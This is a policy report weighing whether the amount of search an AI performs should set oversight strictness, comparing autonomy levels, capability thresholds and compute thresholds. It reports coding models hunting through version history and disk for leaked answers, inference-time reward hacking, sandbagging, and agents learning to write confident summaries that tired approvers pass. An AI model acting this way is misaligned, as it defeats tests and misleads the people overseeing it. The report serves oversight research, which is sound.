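# Should the amount of search an AI system performs set how strictly it is overseen?

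## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Oversight of an AI system means the checks people make on it before and during its use, and their power to stop it. Nobody can check every system equally closely, so developers and regulators choose a property of the system and use it to set how strict the checks should be. At present they usually choose how much the system does without a human, how well it scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or how much computation went into training it. A rival proposal would tie strictness to the amount of search a system performs, meaning roughly how many possible answers or actions it tries before it settles on one. No regime in force appears to use search as its main measure. Anyone assessing the proposal has to assemble it from separate lines of work, which include attempts to measure optimization, experiments on systems that game their own tests,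 and writing on how to govern AI agents.

Suppose a developer asks a language model to fix a bug. In the first run, the model writes one fix, and the developer's automated tests run on it. In the second run, the same model, with the same permissions, writes 1,000 fixes for the same bug, the tests run on all of them, and the developer gets the first one that passed. Does the second run need stricter checks?

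It is not obvious that it does. Any of the 1,000 fixes could have come up as the single attempt in the first run, so the second run adds no new access and makes no new fix possible. It does change the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 at a hard bug is a correct fix, two in 1,000 are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail them. A single attempt will almost always visibly fail, and the chance that the developer receives a wrong fix that passes the tests is 0.2%. With 1,000 independent attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes, and two times out of three the first to pass is wrong. The chance that the developer receives a wrong fix that passes the tests rises to about 63%.

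Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested a version of this on real models. On one set of programming tasks, they drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model, and 1,000 from one of them. Some of the solutions that passed a standard set of tests then failed a more thorough hidden set. They point out that drawing more samples does not make a passing solution more likely to be right, and that the tasks that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where wrong solutions pass the tests more often. The models are old now, but the argument depends on gaps in the tests, which newer models do not close.

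More search can also improve a model's results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model on abstract puzzles, first with 6 samples and then with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). A test score therefore describes a model at a particular search budget, which someone can change after the test.

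### Active search

Active search means generating candidate answers, plans or actions while working on a task, scoring them, and keeping the best. The cycle repeats until the system reaches a target, a deadline or the end of its budget. The amount of search is the number of candidates tried, or the computation spent trying them.

The word "active" distinguishes this search from the long adjustment of a model during training. Active search uses inference compute, the computation performed while a finished model is in use. A model can also use inference compute for a longer chain of reasoning towards one answer. Stroebl and colleagues separate methods that generate many solutions and select one from methods that refine a single solution, but they concede that the line between the two is not always clear.

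The simplest case is best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set it out in a few lines: choose a number n, draw n answers independently from the model, compute a score for each, and return the answer with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no search at all. Going from 1 to 1,000 takes one changed setting and no new model. The scorer can be a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or it can be a set of tests. (With pass-or-fail tests, as in the developer's second run, many candidates may tie for the top score and the system just takes one of them.)

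*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) helped popularize the method as a way to get better results from an existing model. Across several kinds of task with checkable answers, the share of problems that at least one sample solved grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples raised that share by a similar amount. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that a correct answer among the samples helps only if the scorer picks it out.

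Agents search in a less tidy way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that takes actions on its own towards complex goals with only light human supervision. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) sets out the loop inside a coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, starts a history that contains only the task. It sends the model this history and a list of tools. If the model's response calls for a tool, say to open a file or run a command, the harness runs it, adds the response and the result to the history, and queries the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call, and that response is the answer. The loop amounts to a search once the agent tries a fix, sees it fail a test and tries another.

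An agent that searches by acting differs from best-of-n in that each attempt can draw on the results of earlier ones, so 50 tries by an agent may cover more ground than 50 independent samples. The more important difference for oversight is that the agent's attempts are actions, so a bad one has already been carried out by the time it turns out to be bad. In best-of-n, the rejected candidates can go unused, and an overseer can step in after the search, before the chosen candidate is used.

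Autoresearch, a design the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in early 2026, makes an agent's search explicit. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) summarizes the pattern, in which an agent modifies training code, runs an experiment of fixed length, keeps or discards the change depending on the result, and continues unattended overnight. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gives written rules for one such loop, including one idea per experiment, a stop after about 15 experiments without improvement, and a scorecard that the agent cannot edit. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) compares four other agents on medical tasks. Two explore a branching tree of attempts, one follows a greedy search, and OpenAI's Codex directs its own search, so it has no n for an overseer to read.

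### Proxies and reward hacking

A search needs a score to maximize, and that score is usually a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, passing the tests is a proxy for having fixed the bug. Some proxies are very good. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if it is valid, so a system can make any number of attempts without getting a false proof through. Ordinary software tests are less reliable because they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down.

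Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy by means that defeat its purpose. Gui gives an example. Developers train and test coding models on real bugs from the past. The model gets the software as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its own repair works. Gui gave current models 20 such tasks from three large projects, including Linux. When honest attempts stalled, models searched for the repair that human programmers had later made, typically first in the project's version history, then in the raw storage underneath it, then across the whole disk. Gui had removed that repair beforehand, but nearly every model looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. A copied repair would have passed the tests without the model solving anything.

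Distinguishing resourcefulness from hacking takes some judgement. Gui counts it as honest for an agent to browse the full history with a routine command, even if later changes show up there, or to reproduce a repair from its training data. The agent is hacking when it seeks out later material to get the answer.

The term also covers two mechanisms, and a rule about search would affect them differently. Gui's explanation is that the models learned a shortcut, because they trained in environments where the answer had leaked and looking for it was rewarded. Khalaf and colleagues study hacking that can occur without a learned shortcut. In best-of-n, the model stays fixed, but picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours those the scorer happens to overrate. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the item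 was worth. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of picking an overrated answer, whereas a model that has learned to look for leaked answers may do so even if it runs only once.

### What stricter oversight consists of

Strictness has several parts: how much people check, who does the checking, how early they do it, and whether they can stop the system.

The strictest form of control is approval of each action. The agent proposes a command or a payment and waits until a person accepts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists this as "human in the loop". It suits an agent that takes ten actions a day. With 1,000 candidate fixes, approving each action would become a formality or halt the work, and an overseer would do better to approve the rules of the search beforehand and the winning candidate afterwards. Live monitoring is less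 strict, because the system acts freely while a person or another program watches and can step in.

Isolation, or sandboxing, restricts what the system can access. Gui's agents worked in a disposable container with no network connection and could not change the files, so their sweeps of the disk reached nothing of value. On a programmer's own machine, Gui notes, the same commands would have reached other projects and stored credentials. Developers can also limit an agent's tools or its time, and a time limit caps how much it can search. *Auto-MD-bench* stops each experiment after 12 hours. The first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* allows 30 experiments or one hour, whichever comes first.

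Other measures apply before a system reaches the public. Outside testing is done by evaluators who do not work for the developer. A bar on release prevents the system from being released until it meets some condition. Developers' own safety frameworks typically state such conditions in advance, as in "if a model reaches this threshold, we will take these precautions". Both measures are hard to combine with a rule based on search, because the developer decides on release before anyone knows how much search customers will run. Part of the duty to check would therefore have to fall on whoever sets the search budget.

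### The candidate measures

"Amount of search" could mean at least three more precise things. Optimization power is how improbable the achieved outcome would be without optimization, given a ranking of outcomes and a baseline. Researchers usually state it in bits. Search breadth is how wide a range of options the search can reach, including tools, systems and methods that nobody listed. Self-directed pursuit is continuing towards a goal despite obstacles, using subgoals that the system sets for itself.

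Two measures already in use are alternatives to these. An autonomy level grades how much a system does without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, defines five, each named after the role left to the user. A capability score is a system's result on a test of what it can do, and it can be used to decide which safeguards apply.

None of the three readings of "search" is just a count of attempts. A thousand fixes that differ only in variable names are a large search with almost no breadth. It is also hard to tell how much persistence comes from the system itself. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the researchers instructed a coding agent to keep going, and whenever it stopped, a script automatically told it to continue, typically until it had completed 50 to 200 rounds. A good part of the agent's persistence therefore came from the script.

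### Five test systems

An oversight rule has to give sensible results for systems that differ in both how much they search and what they can affect. These five systems will serve as test cases.

1. A chess engine. It may examine millions of positions before a single move, and all it can do with the result is output a legal move.

2. An assistant that makes single payments. Its user names a payee and an amount, and the assistant sends the money. It compares hardly any alternatives.

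3. A coding agent that tries 1,000 candidates overnight and keeps whichever scores best on automated tests. This is close to current practice. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left the same kind of loop running overnight on company data and got 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain.

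4. A strong model that answers one hazardous question, for instance about making a pathogen more dangerous, in a single attempt and without searching. Developers already worry about this case: according to Bengio and colleagues, several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

5. A research agent with internet access and a loosely stated goal, such as "find a way to make our product cheaper". An experiment at Anthropic, which Gardhouse and colleagues recount, gives some idea of how an agent handles a loose brief. The company had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set the prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks, sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and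 tried to contact the company's security team when someone told it that it was a computer program. The research agent would have the whole internet to work with, and nobody has written down which methods it may use.

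## Oversight set by autonomy level

People graded machines by how much they do without a human long before AI agents existed. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces such scales to factory automation in the 1950s and undersea robots in the late 1970s. The undersea scale, which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, had ten steps, from the human operator doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone. The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over, and at Level 5 it needs no driver.

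The driving levels are useful mainly because they specify who has to watch the road. But real systems fall between the levels, and the same problem arises with AI agents. Porter and colleagues point out that the car industry now uses the terms "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around regulatory uncertainty about where Level 3 begins.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, applies the idea to agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the request, which can be another AI agent.

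| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, share out tasks, take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with regular advice from the user | Give feedback, pause the agent, ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, sign off consequential actions, resolve what the agent cannot |
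| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate the levels with a single agent. The model, the tools, the computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The differences are clearest when the agent gets stuck. At level 2, an agent that runs into a paywall tells the user, who decides whether to skip the article. At level 4, it asks the user for an access key when an analysis tool needs one, and if the user has none, it redesigns the analysis to avoid the tool. At level 5, it keeps trying solutions until one works, or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. The definition of the top level therefore already includes some of what this report calls self-directed pursuit, but it doesn't specify how many solutions the agent may try.

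The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. On this view, a developer who releases a level 5 agent has chosen that level of autonomy and cannot attribute it to how capable the model has become.

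"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or the nonprofit evaluator METR, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it never exceeds that level, and the certifier would run its own private tests. A new tool or environment would require renewal. The specifications do not include a search budget, although a certifier could easily add one.

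The test they suggest for assigning a level is harder to reconcile with their main claim. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent works on a set of tasks with a user available to help, and the evaluator looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches it alone counts as level 5. But a more capable agent will need less help, so the level still depends on capability. It also depends on search. An agent with 1,000 attempts per task may reach the success rate alone, while the same agent with three attempts needs a person's help. The evaluator would then assign the two different levels even though nobody had redesigned the user's role.

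### Scales with more than one dimension

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity. Its autonomy scale adapts the levels of driving automation. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with where it acts, which can be in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals and interpreting vague instructions.

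Of these, goal complexity comes closest to search. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder with the number of steps to the exit and the number of choices at each junction, and they note that agents in the middle grades have to explore a much larger space of solutions. But the grade describes the shape of the goal and leaves out how much exploring the agent does. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, looked through a great many continuations before each move. It gets a 2 for goal complexity because all it pursues is winning. ChatGPT-3.5, which wrote its answers without any such search, gets a 3. (The grading is fairly loose. A 3 is meant for agents that break complex goals into subgoals, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning to do this once a request became complex enough.)

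Having several dimensions helps with the five test systems. The chess engine resembles AlphaGo, which scores 3 out of 5 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect nothing outside the game. An overseer who looked only at autonomy would watch a chess engine more closely than a chatbot. Overseeing a dangerous system too lightly is a more worrying error, and autonomy alone would lead to it with the strong model that answers one hazardous question. That model does nothing until its user asks and takes no action afterwards, so it scores low on any autonomy scale, however dangerous the answer is.

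Porter and colleagues use eight dimensions with six grades each, which allows about 1.7 million different profiles. The "underspecification" dimension concerns how people have told the system what to do. It is low for a system that follows written rules and high for one that has only a broad objective. The research agent with the loose brief would score high, and a loose brief also leaves room for a broad search. However, none of the eight dimensions measures the number of candidates. Porter and colleagues also rank no dimension above the others, so a regulator would still have to decide which checks each profile requires.

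*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) is the widest inventory of existing measures. It sorts them under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Under autonomy it lists four rival scales, which differ in whose role they describe. The "consultant" is the AI system in one of them but the user in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's.

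The measures that relate to search are under the other headings. One is the amount of text an agent generates and the number of tool calls it makes per completed task. Another, the loop rate, is one minus the ratio of distinct actions or states to total steps. An agent that takes 100 steps, 20 of them distinct, has a loop rate of 0.8, while one that tries 1,000 different fixes has a loop rate close to zero. Together, the loop rate and the number of steps roughly indicate how much a search has covered, though fixes that differ only in their variable names may still count as distinct. Another measure is how often an agent recovers from its own errors, and a separate test grades initiative and persistence.

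Lassiter and Bent present most of these as measures of quality, so lower spending per task and more frequent recovery both count as good. An overseer might read the same numbers differently, because high spending can mean a long search and frequent recovery can mean an agent that does not give up. These existing measures of efficiency and resilience could therefore form the basis of a search measure.

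### Autonomy on paper and in use

The case for setting oversight by autonomy level is largely practical. Anyone can determine the level from a product's design before it runs, by checking whether the interface has an approval step and whether the user can edit the plan or only stop the run. This takes no experiments and no access to the model's internals. The level also shows who can intervene, which a count of the candidates searched does not. Who can intervene is a central concern of oversight law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it.

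Setting oversight by autonomy level is difficult because users change the level after they get the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of such changes so far. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public API. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so they predate the current models.

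By default, Claude Code asks for approval of every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The same product therefore runs at a higher autonomy level as users get used to it. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

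The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, which fits the claim that autonomy depends on more than capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

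In the wider sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex work, at 67% of tool calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The human involvement figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Agents presumably also search longest on complex tasks, so people may be less involved where search matters most. However, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

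Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the interruption figures show that users step in but not whether they do so at the right moments. Anthropic also cannot reliably link its customers' tool calls into sessions, so in the wider sample it could not tell whether an agent's search involved three attempts at a task or three thousand. Turn length does not measure search either, because an agent can run many candidates in parallel in the time it takes to run one.

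### What overseeing does to the overseer

An autonomy level specifies a role for the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that filling that role makes people worse at it, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases that need a human. With agents, the user also has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. To review requests properly, a user would need to judge each one as an expert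 in the task while keeping track of the whole plan. People do a lot of this work. According to a later study by Anthropic, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system learns to exploit a tired approver by writing confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

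They suggest improving oversight rather than giving up on it. For example, reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's, work in rotation and take enforced breaks, and experts could regularly do the task without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while the plan is still unfolding. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because reading explanations takes the same attention that long sessions use up. They also argue that well-aligned systems would still need overseers, because systems trained on human preferences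 inherit the mistakes of tired humans.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is some evidence against a steady decline, though those users may be taking on harder tasks. Planting errors would be a better test than either, because it would measure what reviewers miss.

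Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed the tests. When a search maximizes its score on those same tests, every candidate that reaches such a reviewer has already passed them, so the human review adds almost nothing to the automated check.

### Three attempts or a thousand

Two coding agents could have the same model, tools and tests, but one might be allowed three attempts at each bug and the other 1,000. Judged by the user's role, both are at level 4, because the user approves a fix before it goes into the product.

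Suppose half the bugs are hard, with the same invented odds as in the earlier example. Each attempt at a hard bug has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct fix and a 0.2% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests. The other half are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct fix per attempt and the same 0.2% chance of a wrong one that passes. The agent submits the first fix that passes.

With three attempts, the agent solves most of the easy bugs and almost none of the hard ones, and about 1% of the fixes that reach the user are wrong. With 1,000 attempts, it submits a fix for almost every bug, including the hard ones, and about 33% of those fixes are wrong. In both cases, the user sees just a fix and a list of passed tests.

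A defender of autonomy levels can correctly point out that the user still approves every final action, so nothing takes effect without a human decision. That may be enough for the assistant that makes single payments, because the payment is all there is to check. In the coding case, the discarded candidates contain information that the user doesn't see. With the numbers above, a fix that passes only after more than ten attempts is almost certainly for a hard bug, and it is wrong two times out of three. If the number of failed attempts were displayed, the user would know which fixes to read closely. The content of the attempts can matter too. Someone who looked only at the final repairs from Gui's coding models would not have learned that the models had searched the disk for a leaked answer.

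Level 4 requires sign-off on consequential actions during the run as well as at the end, but sign-off during the run depends on the agent recognizing which actions are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an open problem. Approval rules also block some of the agent's routes to its goal, and an agent that tries thousands of routes is more likely to find one that no rule covers, even if it isn't trying to evade anyone.

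Policy guidance increasingly recommends human approval at chosen points, based on an action's risk and reversibility, because nobody can approve every step of a long run. Singapore's model governance framework for agents lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Search size is not one of them, although a user could set a limit on it. A related proposal is graduated autonomy, in which an agent earns looser approval requirements by showing that it is reliable. The example of the two coding agents suggests that a record of reliability may not hold when the search budget grows. An agent that makes three attempts per bug builds up a record of 99% correct fixes. If its developer relaxes approval because of that record and later raises the budget to 1,000 attempts, the share of wrong fixes rises about thirtyfold,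 with no further change in the agent's autonomy level.

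## Oversight set by capability scores and training compute

An autonomy level doesn't help much when a strong model answers a single hazardous question, because the model takes no action of its own. Developers handle such cases with capability thresholds. They test what a model can do, compare the results with a written description of a dangerous ability, and add safeguards if the model has that ability. Legislators use a rougher measure, the amount of training compute, to decide which models and companies have special duties.

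### From the test to the safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. Both need safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

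In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

OpenAI's model Astra was the first to reach this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical. Because of this doubt alone, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network and tool access, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls.

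OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI considered all of these results, rather than relying on a single score, and concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later with training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop a task, and advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers.

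The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) matches four capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards include filters on what the model will answer, access controls, and an ongoing search for ways around the filters. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

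Anthropic has loosened the link between threshold and safeguard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also no longer specifies which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. The tests had become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and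 took more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Training compute in law

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore argues for using training compute as a regulatory trigger, to identify the models that need closer attention. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step.

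The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

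None of the three laws counts the computation that users spend running a finished model. They do count some inference compute, because training now includes a good deal of it. SB 53, for example, includes reinforcement learning in its total, and in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts and learns from the ones that score well. The recitals of the EU Act also count compute used to generate synthetic training data. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption fails if a customer can raise the search budget from three attempts to 1,000.

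### What these measures catch

Capability scores and training compute can both be used to set oversight before anyone outside the company has used the model. Training compute can be used even earlier, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A model also cannot lower its compute figure by deliberately underperforming on a test, which OpenAI tracks as "sandbagging". A compute threshold also spares small developers the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

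The stronger argument for capability thresholds is that they cover models that can give a dangerous answer without search or tools. A rule based only on search would give such a model the lightest oversight, even if a single answer could tell a novice how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A capability threshold would require filters before any customer used the model. Any workable rule based on search would therefore also need a capability threshold.

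However, these measures classify the model, not how someone uses it. The coding agent that makes three attempts to fix a bug and the one that makes 1,000 overnight fall in the same class because they use the same model. This would matter less if tests already measured what the model can do with a large search budget.

### One model, several scores

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to test how inference compute affects agents' success on cyber tasks. AISI counts this compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only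 when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

AISI illustrates the consequence with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay much more because they must run many tasks several times each, but an attacker may care about only one target.

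The effect is easier to grasp as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) uses a success rate of 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so the budget affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level. Lyptus Research found a similar jump, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

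The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

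Results outside cybersecurity are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets on five tests in other subjects. The table compares these budgets with those that published evaluations typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
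|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

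The gains on the two software tests were small partly because typical budgets are already large, so the budgets less than doubled. By contrast, HealthBench's budget grew about 600-fold, but its scores hardly moved. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

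The total number of tokens does not determine the score either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run with the full 5 million tokens answered 41.7% of the questions correctly on average. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total across ten shorter runs, at least one run was right on 60.6% of them. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget lowered the scores of three of the newer models. Scores also depended on feedback. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on Humanity's Last Exam repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they were not.

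McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, so their scores apply to a user who can recognize a correct answer. A hacker can do that by running the attack to see whether it works, but a novice with 1,000 different suggestions for altering a pathogen mostly can't tell which are right. High-budget scores are therefore a better guide to the danger in cybersecurity than in biology, unless the user has a laboratory.

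The program around a model can also change its score. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple program for all five tests, and they caution that a purpose-built one can substantially shift the same model's score on a test. Such a program may change an agent's tools and memory as well as how much it searches, so search may not explain the whole difference. A model close to a capability threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the program.

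### Ord's argument against compute thresholds

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a threshold on training compute may miss dangerous models if extra inference compute can raise a model's abilities. Such thresholds made sense while developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones, because training compute then tracked ability. Developers have since found that a model also does better if it computes for longer on each answer. A model trained with less compute than the legal threshold might therefore perform like one above it if its user pays for enough inference. The same model will also be more capable for a rich user than for a poor one.

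Ord thinks that if good performance takes a lot of inference compute, a stolen or freely downloadable model is worth somewhat less, because running it for millions of people becomes expensive. But someone who wants only a few answers about a biological weapon can afford to spend heavily on each one, so more models would be good enough for that person, possibly including some below the threshold.

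Developers can also use inference compute during training, by letting a model work on hard problems for a long time and then training its successor on the results, so that the successor does well without the long search. Repeating the cycle could produce much stronger models of about the same size. Ord considers the consequences for governance less clear in this case, but he identifies a risk that policymakers would know less about the best models, because developers could keep them in-house.

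The most direct reply is from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, who compared published test results for models with different amounts of training and inference compute. Returns to inference compute diminished in every half-year period he examined, and scores eventually levelled off. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. He concludes that the best performance still takes both, and that thresholds remain useful if they allow for some gain from inference. (He wrote this on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. The proposal depends on thresholds of this kind.)

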